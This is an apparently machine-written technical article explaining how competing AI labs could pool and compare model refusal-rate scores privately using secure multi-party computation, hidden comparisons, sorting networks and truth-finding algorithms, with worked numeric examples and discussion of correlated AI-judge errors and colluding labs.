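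Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and warned that a rule of unanimous consent lets any one member paralyse the group. Lowering the threshold prevents this but makes collusion easier. With additive sharing among four servers, three colluding labs learn nothing about the fourth lab's score. With a threshold of three, any three labs can reconstruct it, and with a threshold of two, any two can. Each additional outage the scheme tolerates reduces by one the number of labs that must collude to reconstruct a score.

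For a single sum of four numbers, that looks like a bad tradeoff. If a server crashes by accident, the labs can draw new shares and start again within minutes. Thresholds make more sense for long computations, or if the labs want to store shares for months and query them again.

### Who should run the servers

So far each lab has run its own server. With additive sharing, this means no lab has to trust the others to keep its score private. As long as A keeps its own share secret, the other three labs can't find A's score even if they pool everything they have. This is a strong advantage for companies in close competition, but every lab has to install and secure the software and be online at the same time as all the others.

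The alternative is to send the shares to two or three outside servers that do the computing. In *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026) designed such a system for hospitals that want to pool genetic data. The hospitals send their shares to three servers and take no part in the computation, an arrangement the paper calls "MPC as a service".

Three servers can also multiply secrets without triples. A lab splits its score into three additive shares and gives each server a different pair of them. The product of two secrets then has nine terms, and for each term, at least one server holds both shares needed. Each server computes three terms, masks the result with random numbers that cancel out across the servers, and sends one number to another server. Leroy (2025), in the Collège de France lecture *Secure multi-party computation*, points out that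 the secrets can still be recovered if one server is lost. But any two servers can together reconstruct every secret.

The secrecy of every score therefore depends on the operators staying independent of one another. The design in *Fair and Differentially Private Distributed Frequency Estimation* (Yang, Tjuawinata and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes that the adversary controls at most one server. For AI labs, the operators might be a university, a government institute and an audit firm. They would have to be separate in practice as well as on paper, because three servers rented from one cloud company offer little more protection than one.

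Having a few outside operators run the servers is faster than having every lab run one. De Viti and colleagues ran comparison and sorting tasks with two to eight parties, and every protocol they tried became slower as parties joined. They advise using the smallest group that meets the security requirement, and note that the most mature software is built for two or three parties. That advice matters when the workload is heavy, but four labs that want a mean and a variance have almost no workload and would do better to run the servers themselves. If a dozen companies joined, some of them too small to keep a secure server running, two or three outside operators would be more practical.

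## Comparing hidden scores

The labs can now publish a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 5.3. But lab A claimed at least 95, and counting the scores that reach 95 requires the servers to compare numbers that are hidden from all of them.

The simplest case is the millionaires' problem, which Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, posed in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Yao's first solution handles fortunes of one to ten million. Suppose Alice has 3 million and Bob has 5:

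1. Bob picks a random number, encrypts it with Alice's public key, subtracts 4 (one less than his fortune) and sends her the result.
2. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The fifth gives Bob's random number and the others give gibberish, but she can't tell which is which.
3. She reduces all ten modulo a random prime, leaves the first three as they are because she has 3 million, adds 1 to the other seven, and sends them back with the prime.
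4. Bob looks at the fifth. It is 1 too high, so he is richer, and he tells Alice.

The amount of computation grows with the range of possible values. Refusal rates in tenths of a per cent would need 1,001 decryptions, and 32-bit numbers would need more than four billion. Modern two-party versions avoid this by splitting the numbers into chunks. *TAMI-MPC* (2026) describes one in which the parties split each 32-bit number into eight four-bit chunks and compare each pair of corresponding chunks by oblivious transfer, with 16 messages per pair. They then merge the results so that the most significant pair that differs determines which number is larger.

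### Why shares carry no trace of order

Yao's millionaires each know their own number, but the labs' servers hold only shares of the scores, and comparing shares doesn't show which score is higher. In the earlier example, server A's share of A's score (412) was smaller than its share of D's (861), although A scored 97 and D scored 82.

To add hidden scores, each server only has to add the shares it holds. Comparing scores is harder. When the modulus is a power of two, the servers can get the last binary digit of a secret from the last digits of their shares, since nothing carries into it. But the first digit, which matters most for order, depends on carries from all the lower digits, and no server can work those out alone. In *Improved primitives for secure multiparty integer computation*, Catrina and de Hoogh name comparison as one of the two operations that typically slow complex MPC applications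 the most.

### A comparison, step by step

The usual solution is to hide the number behind a random mask, publish the masked value, and do the bit-by-bit work on the mask. The version below slightly simplifies a protocol from *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

Let the modulus be 256, so that every number has eight bits. The numbers 0 to 127 stand for themselves, and 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1. A number is negative exactly when its first bit is 1. To test whether B's score of 91 reaches 95, the servers need the sign of 91 − 95 = −4, which is 252 modulo 256.

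They also need shares of a random mask *r* that nobody knows, both as a whole number modulo 256 and as eight separate bits, each modulo 2. Suppose *r* is 173, or 10101101 in binary.

1. One server subtracts 95 from its share of B's score, which gives all the servers together a sharing of 252.
2. Each server adds its share of *r* and publishes the result. Everyone learns the masked value *m* = 252 + 173 = 425, which is 169 modulo 256, or 10101001. Since *r* is uniformly random, so is *m*, and it reveals nothing about B.
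3. The hidden difference is *m* − *r*. As in subtraction at school, its first bit depends on the first bits of *m* and *r* and on whether the column to the right had to borrow. It had to if the last seven bits of *r* make a larger number than the last seven of *m*.
4. The servers find out whether it borrowed, in shared form, by looking for the first place where the two numbers differ.

| Place value | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
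|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* (public) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *r* (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do they differ here? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Have they differed yet? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row except the first exists only as shares. The servers get the third row without exchanging messages, by flipping the shared bit of *r* wherever *m* has a 1. The last row also needs no messages, because each entry is the difference between neighbours in the row above. The servers then add the last row's entries in the columns where *m* has a 0. The sum is 1, so *r* is the larger number and the subtraction borrows.

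5. The servers add the first bit of *m*, the first bit of *r* and the borrow, modulo 2. Here 1 + 1 + 1 leaves 1, so the difference is negative and B's score is below 95.

For lab A, the difference is 2. With a fresh mask of 90, the servers publish 92. Both numbers start with a 0 and nothing is borrowed, so the answer is 0, which means A's score is at least 95. Like a Beaver triple, a mask can be used only once.

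Each answer is a bit shared modulo 2, but counting requires shares modulo 256. To convert an answer, the servers add a random bit that they hold in both forms and publish the sum modulo 2. The answer equals the random bit if the sum is 0 and its opposite if the sum is 1, so the servers can compute shares of the answer modulo 256 from their shares of the random bit.

### What a comparison costs

Almost all the work is in the row "Have they differed yet?". Each entry is 1 if its column or any column to its left has a difference, and combining two hidden bits in this way takes one Beaver multiplication modulo 2. Going from left to right takes six multiplications in six rounds. In each round, every server sends its messages and waits for the others'. A tree-shaped calculation needs nine multiplications but only three rounds. For 64-bit numbers, the tree takes 186 multiplications in six rounds.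 The tree is usually worth the extra multiplications, because doing more of them in the same round adds almost no delay. *ORQ* (2025), which describes a system for analysing private data, notes that servers can send independent messages together.

The eight-bit comparison takes five rounds, including one to publish *m* and another to convert the answer. Protocols used to need many more rounds. In a table by Wang and colleagues, a design from 2006 takes 44 rounds, Catrina and de Hoogh's from 2010 takes three, and the fastest by Wang and colleagues takes two. These counts leave out the preparation.

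The masks take the most work to prepare, because no server may know them. In *Improved Primitives for MPC over Mixed Arithmetic-Binary Circuits*, Escudero, Ghosh and colleagues have each server pick a random number and share it both whole and bit by bit. The servers add these numbers together in both forms to make the mask. Adding the whole numbers takes no messages, but adding the bits requires carrying, which takes multiplications. This method reduced the data sent per comparison by a factor of 2 to 60 compared with doing everything on whole numbers.

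Escudero and colleagues built their method into MP-SPDZ, an open-source MPC toolkit. The toolkit can also compare numbers modulo a prime, according to its documentation page *Non-linear Computation*. That method needs a modulus longer than the numbers by a security margin. With a typical margin of 40 bits, an eight-bit difference would need a modulus of about 48 bits.

Wang and colleagues timed 10,000 comparisons of 32-bit numbers. Against a passive adversary, the full set took 0.27 seconds on a simulated local network and 6.1 seconds on a simulated long-distance network with a 100-millisecond delay. Protection against an active adversary raised these times to 1.1 and 11.4 seconds. Rabbit, an established protocol from 2021, took about twice as long or more in each case. However, these speeds depend on an outside dealer who prepares the masks and colludes with nobody. Getting Beaver triples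 from an outsider has the same weakness.

De Viti and colleagues ran 1,024 comparisons in MP-SPDZ, mostly with three parties. Protocols that compute modulo a power of two did about as well as those that work on bits throughout, or better, so the labs would not need a separate system for comparisons. Only garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts the truth table of every logical step, were much faster, but they sent far more data, and the implementation tested supports only two parties.

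### Counting the labs that reach 95

To count the scores that reach 95, the servers run the four comparisons in parallel and convert the answers. Only A's difference is not negative. The servers add up the four hidden answers, subtract the total from 4 and publish the result, which is one, without anyone seeing which lab reached 95.

Near the threshold, a tiny difference in a lab's score can change the count by one. If the true refusal rate were exactly 95 per cent, an honest lab would measure less than 95 about half the time, and the count would be one or zero in nearly a third of cases. So a count of one is weak evidence against A. The labs could agree in advance on a threshold two standard errors lower, which is 93.6 with 1,000 prompts each. The count is still one, but the chance that three or more of four honest labs fall short of this threshold is less than one in ten thousand. The labs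 would have to enter their scores in tenths, which takes 11 bits instead of eight.

### The range and the median

Suppose the labs agree that if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 10 points, they will look for a flaw in the tests before publishing anything else. The servers then have to find the highest score without learning whose it is.

If *b* is the hidden answer to "is *x* less than *y*?", written as 1 or 0, the larger of the two is

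max(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *b*(*y* − *x*)

which takes one comparison and one multiplication. The smaller one is *x* + *y* minus the larger and costs nothing extra. The servers first do this for A and B, getting hidden values of 97 and 91, and for C and D, getting 90 and 82. They then take the larger of 97 and 90 and the smaller of 91 and 82. The difference between the results is 15. A fifth comparison shows that 10 − 15 is negative, and the servers publish only that the range exceeds 10.

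The same four comparisons are enough to find the median. With four scores, the median is the average of the middle two. The servers get the sum of those two by subtracting the highest and lowest scores from the total: 360 − 97 − 82 = 181. They publish 181, which anyone can halve to get 90.5. Labs may prefer the median to the mean because one false score cannot shift it as far.

This is the main component of a sorting network, a fixed list of pairs to compare and, if necessary, swap. Ordinary sorting programs choose each comparison based on the result of the last one, so a server could learn the order by watching which values the program compares. In a sorting network the pairs are always the same, and the servers apply the formula above to the shares without learning whether any values were swapped.

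The count, the range check and the median together take nine comparisons. If the servers do the count while they sort, the whole computation takes 17 rounds. With a delay of 100 milliseconds per round, that is 1.7 seconds, excluding the preparation.

### Searching for the median

Sorting takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of values. *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Pinkas, 2004) instead searches for the value at a given rank, much as someone guesses a number between 0 and 100 by halving the range. In each round, the protocol announces a guess, and every participant counts how many of its own values are below it and how many are above. A secure computation adds up these counts, compares them with the target rank, and publishes only "higher", "lower" or "found".

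This is the search for the second-lowest of the four labs' scores, with midpoints rounded up:

| Guess | Scores below (hidden) | Scores above (hidden) | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4 | higher |
| 76 | 0 | 4 | higher |
| 89 | 1 | 3 | higher |
| 95 | 3 | 1 | lower |
| 92 | 3 | 1 | lower |
| 91 | 2 | 1 | lower |
| 90 | 1 | 2 | found |

The seven answers that the protocol publishes on the way to its result reveal nothing beyond the result itself. The guesses depend only on the public range and the earlier answers, so anyone who knows the result is 90 can fill in the last column.

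The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the range and hardly depends on how many values there are. Each round takes two sums and two comparisons. In the paper's example, two insurance companies want the median life expectancy of all their customers who smoke, and this method takes far less work than sorting.

The search above has no advantage for four labs with one score each. It needs up to 14 comparisons, while the network needs four. It also reveals more, because the median of an even number of scores depends on both middle scores. A second search would publish 91 as well as 90, while the network publishes only their sum. Searching makes more sense if many labs take part, or if each lab enters a separate score for each of several hundred kinds of dangerous request. It would also suit benchmarking, in which a company compares its own figure with those of its peers. This is the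 intended use in *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network* (2019).

### What opened comparisons leak

Publishing the intermediate comparisons in the sorting network too would let the servers relabel their shares and skip the conversion and the multiplication, but everyone would then know, for example, that A's score is higher than B's.

That would give away much of what the labs wanted to hide. The four comparisons show that A beat B and C, and that B and C both beat D, so A has the highest score and D the lowest. D joined on the understanding that nobody would find out it had the lowest score.

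Revealing the comparisons does more damage when a lab combines them with the published median and its own score. B scored 91 and knows from the median that the middle two scores add up to 181, so it can work out that some lab scored 90. B can't tell which lab if the comparisons are hidden, but if they are revealed, it knows that A scored highest and D lowest, so the 90 must be C's.

Aggarwal and colleagues can publish their intermediate answers because the final result already determines them. The labs' median of 90.5, however, does not determine whether B beat D. Unless the labs can prove that their final result determines the intermediate answers, they should keep every intermediate comparison in shares. Publishing the answers would save well under a second for nine comparisons.

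### Testing a secret product against a secret specification

A longer computation has more comparisons to hide, and there is more to gain by opening them. Koll, Abbas and Rosulek (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing*, kept them all hidden in a setting similar to the labs'. A company that designs products such as aircraft parts hires a testing company. The designer wants to keep the product's behaviour secret, and the tester wants to keep secret the detailed requirements it has developed over years.

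The tester writes each requirement as a formula about how measurements change over time. The protocol computes a number called the robustness from the formula and a recording of the product's behaviour. The robustness is positive if the product met the requirement and negative if it failed, and its size shows by how much. The aim is to find an input that makes the robustness negative, because that input exposes a fault.

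The search uses simulated annealing. The program stores one input as its current position and tries another at random. If the new input has lower robustness, the program moves to it. Otherwise, it still moves sometimes, but less often the worse the new input is, so that it doesn't get stuck. Each step therefore requires comparing two robustness values. Koll and colleagues note that two earlier MPC versions of such searches revealed these comparisons, and that in at least one of them this leaked statistical information about the private data.

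The paper's own design runs each step of the search as a separate MPC computation, because a single computation for the whole search would have been impossibly large. The companies hold the hidden values as shares between steps. One computation produces the robustness as shares and passes it to a second, which decides whether to move and picks the next input. Neither company learns the current position, any robustness value, or even which of two robustness values is lower. Only the designer learns the next input, because it has to run the product on it.

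Koll and colleagues tried this on a simulated bicycle, using MP-SPDZ and a protocol secure against passive adversaries. Choosing the next test took less than 80 milliseconds for inputs of up to 100 numbers, at most six times as long as without privacy. This is negligible compared with the minutes or hours an industrial simulation can take. The figure leaves out the preparation and the computation of the robustness itself. It also leaves out long-distance network delays, because the experiments ran on one machine.

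This is good evidence that hiding comparisons is practical even in a search with many steps. But AI labs could not adopt the design as it stands. Deciding whether a transcript contains a refusal usually takes a second AI model, and running one inside MPC takes far more computation than the formula that checks whether a bicycle stays within 20 metres. The designer also sees every test input, which is harmless for a bicycle, but lab A could use the other labs' prompts to train its model to pass.

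## Weighing disagreeing verdicts by estimated reliability

The mean, the median and the count give all four labs the same weight. If D's 82 came from a sloppy test, or A's 97 from a lenient one, that score should count for less, but the labs have agreed not to look at one another's tests. Truth-finding algorithms estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable, using only the sources' agreements and disagreements. Labs could easily run such an algorithm on secret shares, but it is much less clear whether they should believe the result.

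### Estimating truth and reliability together

Each source answers yes or no to each claim on a list, or gives no answer, and these responses are recorded as 1, −1 and 0. A claim is probably true if reliable sources say yes to it, and a source is probably reliable if it says yes to true claims and no to false ones. The algorithm starts with a guess about how reliable each source is, uses it to estimate which claims are true, uses those estimates to update the sources' reliability, and repeats until the estimates settle. Galland, Abiteboul and colleagues (2010) introduced three algorithms of this kind, including Cosine and 3-Estimates.

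Cosine gives every source a trust score between −1 and 1. To get the truth value of a claim, it cubes the trust scores, adds those of sources that say yes, subtracts those of sources that say no, and divides by the total of all the cubed scores. Cubing makes a highly trusted source count for far more than a doubtful one. The algorithm then updates each source's trust score using the cosine similarity between its answers and the current truth values, which is 1 if they match perfectly and −1 if they are opposite. It mixes this similarity with the old score to prevent sudden jumps. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014), a comparison of 12 algorithms, used 80 per cent of the old score and 20 per cent of the new.

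3-Estimates also estimates how difficult each claim is. If a claim has difficulty *δ* and a source has untrustworthiness *θ*, the chance that the source is wrong about the claim is *δθ*, so even a poor source usually gets an easy claim right. A yes from that source counts as 1 − *δθ* and a no counts as *δθ*, and the claim's truth value is the average of these numbers over all the sources that answered.

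Take the claim "Lab A's model refuses fewer than 95 per cent of dangerous requests". B, C and D say yes and A says no. Suppose the difficulty is 0.5, and earlier rounds gave B, C and D an untrustworthiness of 0.2 and A one of 0.8. Each yes counts as 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 and the no counts as 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the truth value is

(3 × 0.9 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.775

A simple vote would give 0.75, so the weights hardly change the result here. They change it much more if A is the trusted lab. With 0.8 for B, C and D and 0.2 for A, the truth value is (3 × 0.6 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.475, and A narrowly outweighs the other three.

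Next, the algorithm updates the difficulty. For each source, it divides the chance that the source was wrong by the source's untrustworthiness, because a mistake by a good source suggests a hard claim. In the first case, that gives 0.225 / 0.2 for B, C and D and 0.775 / 0.8 for A. The average is 1.09, but a probability can't exceed 1, so 3-Estimates normalises its values after every update. It rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and mixes the result with the values rounded to 0 or 1. It then updates each source's untrustworthiness in a similar way, averaging over the claims.

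These refinements do not reliably beat a simple majority vote. On a data set of book authors, Waguih and Berti-Équille found that 99.4 per cent of the values 3-Estimates labelled true were true, compared with 98.0 per cent for majority voting. On flight times and gates, the figures were 70 per cent for 3-Estimates and 82 per cent for majority voting. None of the 12 algorithms they tested consistently outperformed the others, and 3-Estimates gave different results from one run to the next under some settings.

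### Running the algorithms on shares

*Confidential Truth Finding with Multi-Party Computation (Extended Version)* (Saadeh, Senellart and Bressan, 2023) adapts both algorithms to secret sharing. In its example, a creditor wants several financial institutions' opinions of loan applicants, but the institutions will give their opinions only if nobody else sees them. The sources, here the institutions, split their answers between two servers, which run the algorithm and send their shares of the results to the client, here the creditor. The protocol is secure only against passive adversaries, and the two servers must not collude. The client could run one server and a representative of the sources the other.

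The servers add and multiply as in the earlier examples, but the algorithms also need three operations that are slow on shares.

To add up only the sources that said yes, the servers have to know which ones did, without seeing the answers. An equality test would do this, but Saadeh and colleagues avoid it by using the fact that an answer *z* can only be −1, 0 or 1:

- (*z*² + *z*) / 2 is 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise;
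- (*z*² − *z*) / 2 is 1 for a no and 0 otherwise;
- 1 − *z*² is 1 for a missing answer and 0 otherwise.

All three need only one secret multiplication, to get *z*². But if a lab enters 3 instead of 1, the formulas count it as six yes votes and three no votes, whereas an equality test would have ignored it. If the labs don't trust one another, the servers would need to check every answer first.

For division, the servers use the Newton–Raphson method, which improves a guess *x* for 1/*a* by replacing it with *x*(2 − *ax*). Starting from 0.1, successive guesses for 1/4 are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499. Each step takes two multiplications. Their version of the method works only for positive numbers, but Cosine sometimes divides by negative ones. To avoid the comparison needed to find the sign, Saadeh and colleagues also tried inverting *a*² and multiplying the result by *a*. Squaring a small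 number makes it even smaller, which reduces precision, so this version of Cosine uses the trust scores without cubing them.

Dropping the cube can change the sign of a truth value, though they write that it changes only the size. If three labs with a trust score of 0.5 each say yes and one with 0.8 says no, the cubed scores total 0.375 for yes and 0.512 for no, so the answer is no. Without the cubes, the totals are 1.5 for yes and 0.8 for no, so the answer is yes.

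Normalisation is the slowest of the three, because finding the lowest and highest of several hundred hidden values takes many comparisons. The faster version replaces it with a fixed formula, *h*(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 0.25, which the servers can apply without exchanging messages. The formula leaves 0.5 unchanged and never moves a value from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it can't directly turn a yes into a no, though it does change the values that later updates start from. It is supposed to keep all values between 0 and 1, but inputs above 1.5 give results above 1. In the example above, it turns the truth value of 0.775 into 0.64, which raises the difficulty to 1.56. The formula then reduces the difficulty to 1.03, which is still too high for a probability.

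### What the experiments measured

Saadeh and colleagues tested 3-Estimates on Hubdub, a website whose users bet on future events. The sources were 471 users, and the researchers split the 457 original questions into 830 yes-or-no questions. They tested Cosine on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. For this test, the sources were 15 simple image classifiers, each trained on part of the data, and the client asked 120 yes-or-no questions.

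| Version run on shares | Sources | Questions | Seconds per iteration | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Estimates, full normalisation | 471 | 830 | 52.85 | 269 |
| 3-Estimates, fixed formula | 471 | 830 | 0.58 | 266 |
| Cosine, original | 15 | 120 | 0.47 | 12 |
| Cosine, cheaper division, no cubes | 15 | 120 | 0.44 | 12 |

Without the shortcuts, both algorithms gave exactly the same yes-or-no answers on shares as on unprotected data, so the cryptography did not reduce accuracy. However, it made 3-Estimates about 2,000 times slower and Cosine up to 4,000 times slower.

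The fixed formula made 3-Estimates about 90 times faster and changed five answers. Since the number of errors fell by three, four of the changes must have been corrections and one a new mistake. Five changes are too few to show that the formula is more accurate, and the paper doesn't claim it is. The shortcut for Cosine changed two answers and saved almost no time with only 15 sources.

Both servers ran on one computer and exchanged unencrypted messages, so the times include no real network delay. With the comparison protocol described earlier, normalising the Hubdub values would take roughly 260 rounds per iteration, which would add about 26 seconds to each iteration if a round takes 100 milliseconds.

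Computing time is not a serious objection, because labs would have far less data. Four labs that each give a verdict on 100 claims would enter 400 answers, compared with 1,800 in the MNIST test and a table of almost 400,000 possible answers for Hubdub. Accuracy is more worrying. The algorithm got a third of the Hubdub questions wrong even with 471 sources, although Galland and colleagues had shown that majority voting did worse.

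### Few labs and few claims

With four sources, the lab with the highest estimated reliability may just be the one whose estimate is nearest the middle. This can happen with CRH, a widely used truth-finding method for numbers. As Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe it in *RDPP-TD*, CRH starts with an average and weights each source by the negative logarithm of its share of the total distance from that average, so closer sources count for more. It then computes a weighted average and repeats the process.

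CRH fails on the four labs' scores if it starts from the mean, because C's score of 90 equals the mean and gets an infinite weight. Starting from the median of 90.5 avoids this. The distances are then 6.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, so B and C together get 82 per cent of the weight and the new estimate is 90.6. D gets the lowest weight because its score of 82 is farthest from the median, and it would get the same weight even if it were the only lab that had tested the model properly.

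To judge reliability from anything more than this, the labs need many claims that they have all judged. They could divide dangerous requests into 100 kinds and ask, for each kind, whether A's model refuses at least 95 per cent. Even if the correct answers were known, the estimated accuracy of a lab that is right 90 per cent of the time would have a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 claims and 9.5 with ten. Ten claims could not distinguish that lab from one that is right 80 per cent of the time. One mistake in a lab's grading rules could also affect its verdicts on all 100 claims, so they would not be independent tests of its accuracy.

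The normalisation in 3-Estimates can exaggerate small differences between sources, which is a bigger problem when there are few of them. Suppose the four labs have nearly equal untrustworthiness scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. Stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, while rounding them gives 0 for all four. Averaging the two results gives 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5. The algorithm then treats one lab as perfect and another as quite unreliable because of a difference of 0.03, which could easily be chance. With four labs, distorting the scores at the two extremes affects half the vote, whereas with hundreds of sources it would affect only a small part.

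Cosine and 3-Estimates also assume that a source is equally reliable on every claim it answers, apart from differences in difficulty. But lab A may test lab B's model carefully and be lenient with its own, and the algorithm would then apply the trust A earned on B's model to A's verdict on itself. A lab's reliability can also vary between models without any bias on its part. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems are equally easy to attack, but an automatic judge reports success rates of 46 and 60 per cent because it makes different kinds of errors on their outputs.

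### Errors that labs share

Truth finding works best when sources make their mistakes independently. Even honest labs could make the same mistakes, because they use similar methods and grade with AI models trained in similar ways.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival companies. The models judged which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much statistical information as

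*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The three models had a correlation of 0.56 on a general data set and 0.60 on one about safety, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. On the safety data, their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, while a single model was right 71 per cent of the time on average. If four labs' verdicts were as strongly correlated as these models' errors, they too would be worth only 1.4.

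That assumption is pessimistic, because labs would write different prompts and some might use human graders. But choosing graders from different companies would probably not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, sharing a developer made almost no difference among frontier models. The average error correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open-weight models to the six frontier judges helped more. On the safety data, the panel went from being equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges to 3.1, and the accuracy of its majority verdict rose from 67 to 71 per cent.

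Better weights can't recover information that the verdicts don't contain. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All of them were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Established reliability-weighting methods, including Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when given the correct answers.

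A shared grader is the extreme case of correlated error. The grader in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passes 16.4 per cent of hazardous responses and flags 37.9 per cent of safe ones. If those rates applied to a model that responds safely 95 per cent of the time, the grader would pass about 60 per cent of its responses. Four labs using this grader would agree closely on that figure, and truth finding would rate them all as highly reliable.

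Refusals are easier to grade than most behaviour. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two AI judges agreed on whether a response was a refusal about 98 per cent of the time for one model and 99 per cent for another. But replacing one judge with the other raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4 to 17.4 per cent, which would reverse the verdict on a claim that the rate is below 10 per cent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges agreed most consistently on refusals. Lab A's claim in the example is therefore about as favourable a case as labs will find, though two judges that agree can still both be wrong.

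### A colluding majority

Labs might also coordinate their verdicts. Suppose ten claims are true and A says yes to all of them, while B, C and D have arranged to say no. Cosine starts by giving every lab a trust score of 0.8, so the truth value of each claim is −0.5. The verdicts from B, C and D match these values perfectly, while A's are the exact opposite. After one update, the trust scores of B, C and D rise to 0.84 and A's falls to 0.44, which pushes the truth value of each claim down to −0.91. After three updates, A's trust score is negative, so each yes from A counts as evidence for no.

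The numbers would be the same if B, C and D were honest and A was lying about everything, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases from these answers alone.

Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated a similar situation with 50 sources, of which 80 per cent always made false claims. When there were few possible answers, most of the methods did worse than random guessing. False sources contradict one another when there are many possible answers, which reveals that they are unreliable, but on a yes-or-no claim they all agree because there is only one wrong answer.

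Some newer methods try to detect suspicious agreement. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question. Majority voting's score collapsed once these agents outnumbered the rest. A method that discounted agents built on the same base model scored about 0.86 however many the researchers added. When the agents hid their common origin, a method based on how often agents gave the same answers still scored 0.72. Weighting by shared errors scored only 0.46, because the added agents determined the estimated truth and so appeared to make no errors. Discounting agreement helps only when the agents that agree most are not the ones most often right. Competent, honest labs would also agree often, so this kind of method might penalise them.

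In its common form, peer prediction instead gives a source credit when its answers match those of other sources more often on the same question than across unrelated questions. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested a group of sources that always supported one another with generic statements. The group ranked as the most reliable under majority scoring but scored very low under peer prediction. A group of labs that agreed on a separate lie for each claim would be harder to catch, because its answers would vary from question to question as honest answers do.

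Judging labs on a longer history might help. Wu and colleagues designed a system for mobile crowdsensing, in which people use their phones to report measurements such as air quality. Ordinary methods judge these workers only on the current round, so a worker can submit bad data without later consequences. The new system carries each worker's reputation into the next round, and it improved data quality by up to 33.3 per cent over earlier schemes. Labs could likewise build up a record over several years of pooled tests, which would also ease the shortage of claims. But a lab could behave well for years to gain the influence it needs for one important lie, and reputation does not help if the majority is dishonest from the start. Wu and colleagues note that with CRH, a group of more than half the workers can set the result to whatever it likes.

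### Keeping reliability scores secret

In the protocol by Saadeh and colleagues, the client receives the truth value and difficulty of each question and the trust score of each source. The trust scores would help a creditor decide which institutions to listen to. Among labs, however, D's competitors would learn from a low score that D's results were out of line with everyone else's, which the labs had hidden their comparisons to keep secret. Customers and regulators might read the score as a verdict on D's competence, although it measures only agreement with the other three labs.

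The servers can avoid this by keeping the trust scores in shares and publishing only the truth values, which requires no extra computation. Wu and colleagues also treat reputation as private, but their system includes a trust authority, and competing labs would have to agree on one.

Because the scores were hidden, D could not find out that the algorithm had given its result almost no weight, and nobody could see that two labs held most of the weight. The servers could check, by a hidden comparison, whether any lab holds more than, say, 40 per cent of the weight, and use the median if one does. This cap wouldn't stop three colluding labs, but it would limit the damage from unstable estimates.

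### Judging graders from agreement counts

Labs could use disagreements between their graders to work out the minimum number of errors, without guessing who is right. Suppose B's and C's graders mark the same 100 transcripts as refusals or non-refusals and disagree on 20. Exactly one grader is wrong on each of those 20, so they made at least 20 errors between them, and at least one made ten or more. If the labs had agreed that every grader must be more than 90 per cent accurate, at least one grader has failed that requirement.

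Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, generalises this to more labels. The method checks whether all the graders could meet the required accuracy under each possible composition of the unknown answer key, and raises an alarm if no composition allows it. An example with two graders, 25 comparisons and three possible grades has 351 compositions. The longer *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) calculates that requiring more than about 46 per cent accuracy on every grade would have set off the alarm.

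If correct answers exist, then whenever the graders' disagreement triggers the alarm, at least one of them is wrong. This holds even if their errors aren't independent. But the alarm doesn't identify which grader failed, and it isn't triggered when all the graders make the same mistakes, so full agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

Counting disagreements between graders suits MPC well. If two graders give a transcript grades *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, they disagree exactly when *x* + *y* − 2*xy* is 1, and computing this takes one secret multiplication. The servers could add up the results across transcripts and publish only whether the total exceeds the agreed limit. However, the labs would have to grade the same transcripts, so somebody would have to share some.

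Labs could get more out of the counts by assuming that their graders make independent errors. Three graders choosing between two labels can vote in eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of one label and each grader's accuracy on each label. NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a tutorial for a software package, applies this method to three models that checked 281 arithmetic solutions for mistakes. One grader's estimated accuracy on the correct solutions came out at 103.6 per cent. That is impossible, so labs that got this result would at least know that the errors weren't fully independent.

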